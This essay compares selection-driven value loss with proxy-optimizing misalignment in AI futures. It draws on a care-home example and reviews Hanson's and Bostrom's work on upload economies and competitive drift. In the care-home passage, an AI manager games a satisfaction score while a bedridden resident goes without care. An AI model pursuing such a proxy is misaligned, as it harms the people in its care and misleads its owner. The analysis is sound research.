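# Selection-driven value loss and proxy-optimizing misalignment as routes to bad AI futures

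## Two ways a future run by AI could lose what people value

Researchers have described two broad ways a world run largely by AI systems could end up with little that anyone cares about. In selection-driven value loss, valued activities, experiences or agents decline because competitors that do without them gain resources or multiply faster. In proxy-optimizing misalignment, an AI system pursues a measurable stand-in (a proxy) for what its owner wants, to the point where doing so no longer serves what the owner wants. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a case of the first, in which software minds compete until nothing worthwhile is left. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a case of the second, in which a society is steered by whatever machines can easily measure.

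A solution to one of these problems could fail to solve the other, though the two are easy to confuse. In both, the world can look prosperous for a long time while it goes wrong, and it may be hard to find a culprit. An ordinary business illustrates the difference.

### One care home, two towns

Suppose the owner of a care home for old people puts an AI system in charge. It draws up the rotas, orders the food, answers the families and decides how the staff spend their hours. The owner wants her residents to live well, but she can't check that from an office, so she judges the AI by a satisfaction score from a form that residents fill in each month.

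The manager learns what raises the score. Handing out the form after Sunday lunch adds a few points, and so does having a carer sit beside the resident and help with the answers. An hour of staff time among the talkative residents in the lounge raises the score more than an hour spent turning a bedridden man who can't hold a pen. Over the months, staff spend more of their time in the lounge, and the score rises while the bedridden man develops sores.

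In a second town every home has an AI manager that does exactly what its owner asks. Some owners pay for someone to sit and talk with each resident for an hour a day. Others don't, and charge less. Families on tight budgets choose the cheaper homes, which fill up, make money and open new branches under copies of the same manager. The homes that pay for conversation lose residents and close. To avoid closing, a few of their owners order the hour cut, and their managers carry out that order too. Every manager has obeyed its owner, but in the end hardly any residents of the town's homes have someone to talk to.

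Human managers have already produced something like the first town. The US government publishes nursing homes' fall rates on a website meant to help families choose a home, and it takes the figures from the homes themselves. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG (2025), in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls it examined. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, compared hospital records from 2011 to 2017 with the reports of 13,179 homes. One group of homes reported only a third of their serious falls on average and another reported 94 percent, although their residents went to hospital for such falls at nearly the same rate. The under-reporting group had a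 slightly higher mean quality rating, which draws on the homes' own reports (3.69 stars out of five, compared with 3.52). It did worse on the ratings that draw on state inspections and payroll records.

A proxy can be a good guide. In *A cross-sectional study exploring the relationship between regulator quality ratings and care*, Towers, Palmer and colleagues (2019) assessed 293 residents of 34 English care homes. After allowing for differences in residents' health, they found a better quality of life in homes that the regulator's inspectors had rated good or outstanding. So the owner in the first town can reasonably use a score, but she runs into trouble once something capable starts searching for every way to raise it.

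The evidence for the second town is more mixed. Using data on 10,000 English care homes, Forder and Allan (2014), in *The impact of competition on quality and prices*, estimated that more competition lowered both price and quality, and that quality fell because lower prices left homes with less revenue. Espuny Pujol, Hancock and colleagues (2021), in *Market concentration, supply, quality and prices paid by local authorities*, found that local conditions favoring a few large providers had no significant effect on average quality, but that such areas had far fewer places and somewhat higher costs to the public. So competition can lead homes to cut care that costs money, but it doesn't always, and towns without it may be short of beds.

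### What counts as doing what the owner wants

An AI system's principal is the person or organization it acts for. In the example, the principal is the owner, not the residents, even though the home exists for them.

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, gave the definition this debate mostly relies on. A system has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. Christiano's example is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may buy apples for someone who prefers oranges and still be aligned, because the definition covers motive, not knowledge or skill. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, since it isn't clear what "trying" means for a machine or how to determine what a person wants.

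The distinction between incompetence and misalignment helps sort cases, even if it is imprecise. AI managers already exist as experiments, and their best-known blunders are mostly failures of competence. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a Stockholm café with human baristas and a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent was told to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details. It obtained permits and hired staff, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, apparently because its earlier orders had dropped out of its working memory. Another AI manager, in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that this manager had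 forgotten the policy it wrote itself. Better memory might fix these failures.

Better memory would not fix the manager in the first town, because it already does its job very well as the score defines it. Whether it lacks intent alignment depends on details the story leaves out. If it would pursue the score whatever the owner said, it isn't aligned with her. If it believes the score is what she wants, it is aligned but mistaken, though an aligned manager would also consider when to ask her, and bedsores seem like a good reason to ask. If she cares only about the score, the manager is doing exactly what she wants, and the residents suffer because of her values.

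Such gaps arise easily with machines. A human deputy told to "raise satisfaction" knows without further instruction that some ways of doing so are unacceptable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an AI agent doesn't know an organization's standards of conduct unless someone supplies them, and that it faces no real consequences for breaking them.

### How selection works without anyone wanting it

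The drift in the second town can happen without anyone being greedy or deceitful. It requires variation, differential growth, and inheritance or copying. The homes vary because some pay for conversation and some don't, this difference makes one sort expand faster than the other, and each new branch runs the way its parent did. If any of these conditions is missing, the drift stops. For example, if every new branch chose its policy by tossing a coin, the success of cheap homes would do much less to spread their policy.

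The advantage can be slight. Suppose the homes that pay for conversation start with 95 percent of the beds, a ratio of 19 to 1, and the cheaper homes' beds grow 10 percent a year relative to theirs. After *t* years the ratio is 19/1.1^*t*. It reaches one to one in year 31, and by year 62 the conversational homes have only 5 percent of the beds. With an edge of 1 percent a year, the halfway point comes after about 296 years. The calculation doesn't depend on what the managers want, but it does assume that the edge lasts. If families began to pay extra for conversation, the ratio would stop falling. The calculation also assumes a pace limited by the time it takes to build and finance homes. Software can be copied faster, and if each round took a week, 31 rounds would take about seven months.

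Whether selection removes something depends on why people value it. Terminal values are things people want for their own sake, and instrumental values are things they want as a means to something else. Conversation that impresses visiting families brings in customers, so a home under pressure has a reason to keep it. Conversation with a woman who has no visitors brings in nothing, so the home cuts it first, even if it matters more to her than to anyone else in the building. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't make managers act differently. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (his name for a terminal value).

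The early versions of this argument were about uploads, which are human minds copied into software, rather than AI managers. An upload starts out with a human's values and doesn't need a principal, so if competition among uploads leads to a joyless world, the cause can't be a machine that misread its instructions.

All of this requires several competitors. In a multipolar world, several powers or many AI systems compete and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), that power must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a powerful enough machine would qualify. In the example, a council with authority over every home could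 require the hour of conversation, but it could also require something dreadful. When one state among many goes bad, its people can leave and its rivals can overtake it, but a bad singleton has no rivals and leaves people nowhere to go.

### The question that separates the two

For any story about a bad future with AI, we can ask whether the bad outcome would still happen if every AI did what its principal wanted. The first town would avoid it, provided the owner really wanted her residents to live well. The second town would not, because every AI there already does what its principal wants. Faithfulness and competition can vary independently, which gives four cases.

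| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful agents** | Residents get whatever the owner wants for them. A kind owner provides company, and a callous one needn't. | The second town: homes that pay for conversation lose ground and close. |
| **Unfaithful agents** | The first town: the score rises while residents go without care. | Both at once: managers inflate their scores, and the homes that inflate most and spend least take the market. |

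People who put their hopes in alignment have most reason to worry about the top right cell, and several papers from 2026 argue that such cases can occur. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system can match its specification perfectly and still take part in collective dynamics that do harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likens such failures to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each sensibly use a shared resource ruin it together. There is less support from laboratory work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the same case from experiments on groups of interacting agents, but concedes that none of the experiments established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The case relies heavily on the parallel with human markets.

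"Strong competition" also covers two things that can have opposite effects. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans who trade with AI systems far more productive than they are. When several AIs compete to work with the humans, the humans' share rises. But in the paper's illustration, the arrangement that benefits both sides breaks down sooner when the AI population changes by selection among variants than when it is fixed. The second town has both rivalry over customers, which gives families lower prices, and selection over generations.

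*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers some grounds for optimism even about the bottom right cell. It proves that a person who consults many misaligned AIs can do nearly as well as with a single perfectly aligned one, once the AIs have settled into their best strategies against one another. The main condition is that the person's interests lie in the convex hull of the AIs' interests, meaning that some weighted average of the AIs' interests equals the person's. Suppose a daughter choosing a home for her father consults one adviser biased toward low prices and another biased toward medical safety. If she cares only about price and safety, the two advisers can together cover her wishes. But if she also cares whether he has anyone to talk to, and neither adviser gives that any weight, no weighted average of their interests will match hers. The theorem doesn't cover values that every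 competitor leaves out, and those are the values at stake in selection-driven value loss.

### Work, control and the things themselves

Stories of both kinds mix up three losses. Human labor can lose its place in the economy, humans can lose control over what happens, and the things people value can disappear. Each can happen without the others.

If machines did all the work in a care home, but the owner and the families still decided how it ran and the residents thrived, people would have lost their jobs there and little else. Losing control is a separate matter from losing jobs. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom allows for a friendly superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules almost unnoticed. Nobody could vote it out, but life under it might be excellent.

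*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that in practice the first loss tends to lead to the second. For over a century, about 60 percent of US national income has gone to labor, and firms and governments have had to take some account of people because they needed them. In the milder of the paper's two scenarios, relative disempowerment, labor's share falls toward zero and people stay well off through investments or state payments, but they lose their say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs amid apparent wealth.

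People can lose what they value before anyone loses their job or nominal control. The English care homes in Forder and Allan's data had human staff and managers, and elected councils paid for many of the residents, but quality still fell with competition.

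## 1994 to 2004: upload economies and Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios

If human managers can bring about such losses, software copies of humans can too. In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy a brain into a computer before learning to write an intelligent program. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research and was in his first year of graduate study in economics, suspected that AI might be hard enough for uploads to arrive first.

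As Hanson describes it, making an upload takes little understanding of how people think. Engineers would need a good enough model of each small part of a brain, such as a cell or a synapse, and a scan of how the parts connect. He compares this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. The upload would behave as the scanned person did, with the same wants and job skills. It could also make a trained successor as soon as somebody paid for the hardware, whereas a person takes decades to raise and train one.

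### The copied lawyer

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would have all her training but would have to find its own job, home and spouse. She agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, a lender can pay for the new hardware and the copy can repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept for a copy.

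Hanson argued that it would hardly matter if most uploads refused such offers, so long as a few accepted and couldn't conspire to keep their wages high.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract law, which supports 1,000 human lawyers at $100,000 each. Running an upload costs $1,000 a year, and repaying the loan that paid for its creation costs another $500 a year. An upload called Ana accepts copies of herself as long as each can earn $20,000 a year. If clients' total spending stays the same, she stops when there are 5,000 lawyers. Another upload, Ben, accepts copies as long as each can earn $2,000, so he continues until there are 50,000 lawyers. By then, anyone who insists on more than $2,000 has left the trade. Every contract lawyer is now a copy of Ben, with $500 a year left to spend after hardware and debt. Clients get fifty times as much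 legal work as before for the same money.

Ben's habits now affect whether he can earn his minimum. Suppose he spends a tenth of his working day at the piano, and one copy gives it up. That copy drafts about 11 percent more contracts on the same hardware, so it can charge 10 percent less for each and earn what it did before. A Ben who still plays and matches the new price earns $1,800, which is below his minimum, unless playing keeps him sharp enough to make up the lost time.

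Hanson expected selection over many rounds of copying to favor whatever gave a line of copies the highest long-term return on its investments, including leisure. Uploads would keep leisure that paid for itself but lose "frills." Those who copied themselves just because they liked being numerous would also lose out, since they would spend money on copies that didn't earn it back.

This could happen fast, because copies inherit their values almost perfectly and factories could produce new hardware for them far more quickly than people can raise children. Lenders would speed it up by seeking capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be most likely to repay. Hanson thought parenthood would compete poorly with copying, since a child needs years of support and a copy arrives trained. He also expected uploads to lose much of their fear of death, and to see the deletion of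 a failed copy as something like forgetting a drunken party. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* explains how employers would benefit from this attitude. An employer could save an upload at its most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward, as long as the upload didn't object.

Hanson still didn't present his scenario as a tragedy. Wages would fall, but total wealth would rise, and ordinary people who owned shares in firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. If governments had to do something, he advised them to tax uploads rather than ban them. He admitted in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

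### Bostrom's two worlds

Nick Bostrom circulated a draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* in 2001, and Hanson was among those who commented on it. It describes the same cheap copying and falling incomes, but a much worse outcome. Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution's long record of producing more complex and capable life gives us reason to trust where it goes next. He replied that the record may be luck, since nobody is around to observe the planets where things went badly, and that even a dependable trend toward complexity could stop producing anything of value.

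In Bostrom's first scenario (the mindless outsourcers), engineers learn to separate an upload's mind into modules and to connect modules taken from different minds. Uploads start to rent abilities they used to have. An upload that can hire excellent arithmetic and language modules doesn't need those skills itself. Eventually it hires an executive module, which scans its goals and manages its life accordingly. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, which gives them an advantage in the market. An upload that keeps its own faculties may be happy, but it is less efficient and over time loses out to those that outsource.

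The process could end in a rich society of intricate and very intelligent systems, none of them conscious. Bostrom called this in effect an uninhabited society, and he feared that nobody would be there to benefit from its economy. He had no objection to machines replacing biological humans, because he thought it made no fundamental moral difference whether a mind ran on neurons or silicon.

Renting arithmetic wouldn't do this on its own, since people who use calculators remain conscious. The scenario also requires that the most efficient arrangement of modules contain no conscious mind, and Bostrom didn't claim to know that. He allowed that a language module and a mathematics module might need to fit each other so closely that bundles of roughly human size would be the most efficient. He claimed only that we have no compelling reason to be confident that they would be.

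In the second scenario, "all work and no fun," workers are still conscious but lose nearly everything else that fills people's lives. The winning strategy is non-stop, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal of some economic measure, which leaves no time for friendship, jokes, sport or music.

One objection is that competition produced humans, and humans love music. Bostrom's answer was that our species is in evolutionary disequilibrium, because our inherited dispositions don't maximize reproduction in the modern world. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him, but hardly any men want to. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stopped changing, selection would eventually make groups like the Hutterites dominant. They are Anabaptists who oppose birth control and average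 nine children per woman. Bostrom (2009) later wrote that under those conditions, Malthus would eventually be right that population growth keeps workers poor.

Average incomes have risen for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. Bostrom attributed this to humans' limited interest in having children and slow maturation. Uploads would mature instantly, and their numbers might double in days. A state that guaranteed an income to every new copy would soon go bankrupt. Colonizing space wouldn't help for long, because even expansion at the speed of light increases resources only polynomially, while unrestrained copying increases the population exponentially.

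Disequilibrium can't explain everything, because people danced and told jokes in the Pleistocene, long before contraception and welfare programs. Biologists explain much of this behavior as displays of fitness that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit bird can survive with, so it is a reliable sign of fitness, and a good joke may likewise be a reliable sign of a good brain. If advanced minds still need to prove their quality to one another, art and humor might survive as ways of doing so.

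Bostrom was skeptical, because many displays in nature serve sexual selection and uploads would reproduce without sex. Inspection could also replace display. Lenders today rely more on bank statements than on an applicant's watch, and a future auditor might examine an upload's mind directly. A display can also be costly without having any value in itself. His example was the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

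Art would not necessarily vanish. An auditor can probably verify that someone is solvent more easily than that they are good company, and performance may remain the most efficient way to prove some qualities. But this is weak protection for art, because any way of checking a mind that takes fewer resources than a performance would remove the performance's commercial purpose.

### Losing everything, or losing a share

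Bostrom called agents eudaemonic if they keep consciousness and do worthwhile things for their own sake. Competitors could defeat them in two senses. They might take over the eudaemonic agents' resources until none of those agents were left. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept shrinking.

Suppose eudaemonic agents and their competitors start with equal wealth, and the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 2 percent a year while their competitors' grows by 3 percent. After 500 years the eudaemonic agents have less than 1 percent of the total, but they are about 20,000 times richer than they were, so the outcome doesn't look much like a catastrophe.

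Bostrom argued that it would still be one. He doubted that such a minority could protect its property forever. Even if it could, its competitors would have used up space, sunlight and matter that might have supported worthwhile lives. This second point holds only if the eudaemonic agents could have used those resources themselves, and Bostrom allows exceptions elsewhere in the paper. He says that the aim is to maximize the total resources eudaemonic agents have, and that unconscious robots with their own property might raise that total even while reducing the agents' share. So a falling share is bad mainly when the stock of resources is fixed, as it eventually is in a finite universe.

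### Why Bostrom doubted the market

One response would be to stop the joyless competitors from appearing. Error-correcting codes could prevent random copying mistakes, but minds also change as they learn, mature and add new modules, and nobody could foresee all the results without freezing society. Bostrom also thought it was already too late, because some people alive now would gladly upload, copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them spread.

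Bostrom thought a more practical policy was to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. But these minds may not need a subsidy. People who like holidays pay for them without one, and uploads who cared about music might likewise set aside money for it. A free market might then strike a sensible balance between work and play.

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt this. If the non-eudaemonic agents became immensely powerful, they could seize the others' property in a coup, or they could lobby governments for laws that gradually took it. Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what somebody already owned, and the unclaimed resources of space would go to whoever arrived first, in a colonization race that Hanson had modeled separately.

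Eudaemonic values might also disappear gradually unless the agents who held them lived forever without changing their preferences, or passed those preferences on intact. If 1 percent of the remaining eudaemonic agents lost their taste for worthwhile activity in each generation and nobody regained it, half would have lost it after 69 generations, which uploads can get through quickly. In a footnote, Bostrom suggested "safety pacts", in which an agent gives trusted friends, or an earlier copy of itself, the power to reverse changes it wouldn't have approved of beforehand. These might slow the loss considerably.

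His remaining reason was the free-rider problem. A million people may all want eudaemonic life to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else and eudaemonic life disappears. The problem doesn't stop anyone from paying for a good life of their own, but it means markets do a poor job of meeting their wish for others to have such lives long afterward.

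### Selection among rival powers

Suppose a country adopts the tax and the subsidy. Its citizens keep their intact minds and leisure time, but its economy grows a little more slowly than its neighbor's. Bostrom argued that in the long run the neighbor outgrows it, and the country becomes marginal, disappears or gives up the policy. Selection now acts on competing powers instead of individuals. A government that foresaw this might give up the policy early, so the damage could begin well before any rival overtook it. Only a singleton, a power with no rivals, could keep protecting eudaemonic life.

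This is the second town from the care-home example, with countries in place of homes. It can fail at several points.

The argument assumes that worthwhile activity makes those who engage in it less competitive. Bostrom acknowledged that we have no strong reason to accept or reject this assumption. If contented minds did better work, a country could protect them and prosper.

The policy must also reduce growth. A government that paid for music by taxing yachts might replace one kind of spending with another and invest as much as before. Its neighbor pulls ahead only if it reinvests what it saves on music. A country that grows more slowly collapses if larger powers can seize its territory or cut off its supplies, but if its defenses hold, it survives with a smaller share of the world economy.

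Another difficulty is that Bostrom defined "singleton" broadly enough to include a stable alliance of leading powers and even a widely shared, self-enforcing moral code. This makes the conclusion nearly circular, because almost anything that could restrain competition worldwide would count as a singleton. The conclusion does still imply that countries could not solve the problem by each acting only at home.

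Hanson reached a similar conclusion by thinking about law enforcement. In 2006 he argued by email with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had attacked his upload essay as a dismal, elitist utopia. Hughes wanted laws to protect uploads, such as a 50-hour limit on the working week and a rule reserving 30 percent of an upload's processing time for its own enrichment. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson answered with an example. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100 a year. A man starting a business that needs 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year to employ them legally. He could instead run 10,000 copies of himself on hidden computers for $10,000, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop this, inspectors might have to check every computer able to run an upload, and no country could be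 allowed to serve as a haven for cheap labor. Hanson concluded that this would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

Bostrom described a way some eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning a singleton. If agents fought over resources, their alliances would probably shift and include both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents. When two plants compete for the same patch of soil, the less efficient one usually dies out, but advanced minds, unlike plants, could negotiate. They might also be able to bind themselves permanently by letting allies inspect their motives and lock them in. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning alliance would then have a guarantee of safety that their partners could never withdraw.

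This concession matters because it means that less efficient agents don't have to go extinct. Their survival would depend on the commitments holding and on nobody using a weapon that kills everyone. The eudaemonic agents would also need to bargain early, while they still had enough wealth to be useful allies. Bostrom regarded this as a wasteful and dangerous indirect way to reach a singleton, since an alliance with permanent terms and no remaining rivals would itself be one.

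### Everyone keeps their word

No one in Hanson's story has to betray anyone. If Ben counts as an agent for his clients, he is a faithful one, since he drafts the contracts they order. He also repays his lender, and his copies agreed to exist on those terms. The investors who chose him got the reliable borrower they wanted.

Bostrom's executive module is an even clearer case, because its job is to identify its customer's goals and fulfill them as well as possible. Customers would have good reason to hand more of their decisions to a module with perfect intent alignment, whereas they would learn to keep important choices for themselves if the module cheated them. Faithful service could therefore speed up the outsourcing and bring the uninhabited society closer.

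Bostrom's first doubt about markets involves theft by rivals, which can happen even if the victims' own agents stay loyal. His other two doubts don't involve theft. He proposed laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. He thought these laws might help in particular cases, but that we couldn't rely on them alone if competition led to bad outcomes by default. In the futures he described in 2004, making AI do what its owners intend would therefore remove some dangerous competitors, but competition would continue.

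### Hanson's defense of the em world

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) expands the 1994 essay into a book-length forecast about uploads, which Hanson calls "ems". He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once about 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. In his scenario, most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. These copies work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it, and most are temporary, ending or retiring when a short task is done. They are poor, but they spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds and needn't suffer hunger, pain or sickness.

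The verdict depends partly on how poor they are. In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asked whether wages would be 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence, and thought Hanson was hinting at 50. Ben might keep his piano at 50 percent, but could hardly afford to at 1 percent.

Hanson and Bostrom disagree partly about how much of a human mind competition could remove. The later chapters of *The Age of Em* argue that brains are too complex for anyone to redesign much, so ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. They are more likely to become less inclined toward art, sex or parenting. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that ems would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, including desires that no longer served a function.

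The two forecasts also cover different periods. Hanson's em era lasts only a year or two by the calendar, although it seems far longer to fast ems. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end once people could merge minds or split off parts of them, and that it was particularly hard to see beyond that point. Bostrom's scenario of mindless outsourcers begins almost exactly at that point. Both forecasts could be right if Hanson's busy, recognizably human ems come first and Bostrom's mindless economy follows.

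They also judge the em world by different standards. The book's chapter *Choices* cites a survey in which people evaluating possible futures cared mostly about how warm, honest and caring the inhabitants would be. Hanson thinks ems do well by that test, and also by a utilitarian test that counts how many creatures find their lives worth living. In the exchange with Hughes, he said that creating such lives is good, and that preventing vast numbers of them counts against policies to raise upload wages sharply. In philosophy, the "repugnant conclusion" is the idea that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one. Hanson said it had never seemed repugnant to him.

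Bostrom leaves open whether a typical emulation would suffer or enjoy its work. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom 2017), an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, warns readers against imagining how they themselves would feel in an emulation's place. But in the 2004 paper he held that a world of conscious drudges would be radically impoverished, because the activities that give life much of its meaning would be gone. A trillion contented workers, who would count heavily in such a world's favor by Hanson's standard, could still be a terrible waste by Bostrom's.

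Hanson asks readers to look at the em world from its residents' point of view before they reject it. That is reasonable advice, but employers could shape that point of view. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), objected that employers would copy the most robot-like humans they could find, humble workaholics with almost no personal life. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) went further, suggesting that employers might give ems the equivalent of a permanent dose of stimulants, or take control of the parts of their minds that produce feelings of reward. An em treated that way would say its life was good, whatever else it had lost.

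## 1998 to 2013: does competition select values, or only patience and saving?

In the upload economy, the copy of Ben who gave up the piano could undercut the copies who kept it. But a copy who loved the piano could work as hard as his rival, save the money, and play once he was rich. If agents can generally postpone what they value in this way, competition selects against impatience but not against their ultimate aims, and much of Bostrom's pessimism was misplaced.

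### A race for unclaimed stars

Delay seems most dangerous where resources are unowned and the first to arrive takes everything. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models such a race, mainly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In the model, a "seed" lands at an oasis, a place with concentrated resources such as a star, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. Colonists choose how long to grow before launching, how far to send the seeds, how fast the seeds fly and how well they withstand collisions.

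Hanson assumed that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. He thought such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that colonists' values differ or can mutate, that each colony acts on its own, and that the wave of colonization has been spreading long enough for the fastest lineages to reach the front. To keep the mathematics manageable, he supposed that technology has stopped improving, that a seed gets only one try at landing, and that oases are alike, though he relaxed this last assumption later in the paper.

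Let *R* be the resources a colony can put into launching seeds, *C* the cost of each seed, and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive the trip. The expected number of survivors is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Each generation covers a distance *x* in a time *T*, which includes the stay at the oasis and the flight. A lineage with *G* below 1 dies out. The lineages at the very front are therefore those that achieve the highest speed, *x*/*T*, while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

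At the front, *G* is exactly 1, meaning that however many seeds an oasis launches, on average only one founds a new colony. This is because if a lineage had two survivors per generation, some of its descendants could fly a little farther or leave a little sooner, lose more seeds on the way, and still pull ahead.

A made-up example shows how this affects colonists who want anything besides speed. Suppose dust and breakdowns destroy half the remaining seeds every 10 light-years, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and a colony can build 1,024 of them in 100 years. A colony that puts everything into seeds can expect one to survive a trip of 100 light-years. Each generation takes 100 years of building and 200 of flying, so the lineage advances at a third of the speed of light. A second lineage spends half its resources on gardens and launches 512 seeds. It can reach only 90 light-years per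 generation, so it advances at 0.321 of the speed of light. The gardeners are only about 4 percent slower, but after a million years they are about 12,000 light-years behind, and by the time they reach any region, other colonists have taken the best of it.

The example also shows where the "burning" comes from. The first lineage uses twice as many resources on seeds as the gardeners but gains very little speed. Colonists in Hanson's model would also use almost any amount of resources to make their seeds tougher. If the risk per light-year is constant, a trillion plain seeds at the front are worth only as much as a million that are twice as penetrating.

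Colonists who fall behind through bad luck stay longer at each oasis and try more kinds of oasis as the good ones fill up. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they go on trying to catch up with the front and build nothing lasting where they are. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A region could look empty long after colonists had passed through it, and they could have missed an occasional solar system like ours.

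Hanson concluded that colonists at the front would come to care mainly about whatever it takes to stay there, regardless of what their ancestors wanted. But selection in the model acts on what colonists do, such as how long they stay in one place and how far they fly. His conclusion about values follows only if we also assume that nobody races for the sake of something else.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

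In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman questioned that assumption. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that start colonizing at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later wrote of "locust-like values", which favor growing and consuming resources for their own sake.) Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start using resources to create good lives.

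The gardeners in the invented example fell behind because they gardened on the way. If they had waited, their seeds would have needed to carry only an instruction to garden later. Shulman tried to estimate how much such an instruction would slow a self-copying probe. The probe needs huge stores of technical and astronomical data in any case, perhaps many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), so the instruction might add one part in a billion to its memory. Because its engines, fuel and factory equipment could weigh far more than its memory, he suggested that the Eudaimonians might lose a trillionth of their speed. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, much less than the difference a few collisions or an unlucky gap between stars would make.

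These are guesses about machines that nobody has designed, but they could be far off without undermining the argument. If the penalty were a million times larger, the Eudaimonians would be 10,000 light-years behind after the same trip, or about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

The argument requires the race to end. If unclaimed stars went on forever, even a disadvantage of one trillionth would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. In our universe, space is expanding and distant galaxies are receding faster than nearby ones, so colonists could only ever reach those within some billions of light-years. Selection can therefore act only over that distance, and the Eudaimonians can stop racing once they reach the limit.

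One reply to Shulman was that his strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control. He answered that programming self-control into a probe isn't the same problem as finding a human with that much patience.

Hanson had already conceded part of Shulman's point a few years earlier. In a chapter about life a million years from now, Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, allowed that a lineage could stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources, at oases far behind the front, to colonists who settle down. The race selects against this only weakly. A few settlers would be enough to repopulate a whole region, and he assumed that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would cost more than it was worth, so the first settlers could keep what they held. What they did with it would depend on fairly arbitrary habits inherited from their racing ancestors.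 (He put the chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants at 5 percent or more.)

If that is right, values that selection has barely touched would shape most of the settled universe, whether they belong to a Eudaimonian or to someone who wants every planet covered with statues of himself. Much also depends on defense requiring few resources. If holding an oasis took nearly everything it produced, settlers would never have much left for good lives. Hanson thought invasion would rarely be worth the resources it took, but he allowed that attackers might have enough resources for long-distance weapons able to destroy an oasis.

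A civilization can also keep its share of the stars and still lose most of their value in the race for them. In a standard economic model of contests, each rival wins a share of a prize equal to its share of total spending. If *n* equal rivals each do what is best for themselves, together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of what the prize is worth, which is half for two rivals and 90 percent for ten. This competition is negative-sum, since the rivals would have received the same shares if they had all agreed to spend almost nothing. Patience doesn't help, because the Eudaimonians want the stars as much as the Locusts do and have the same reason to spend.

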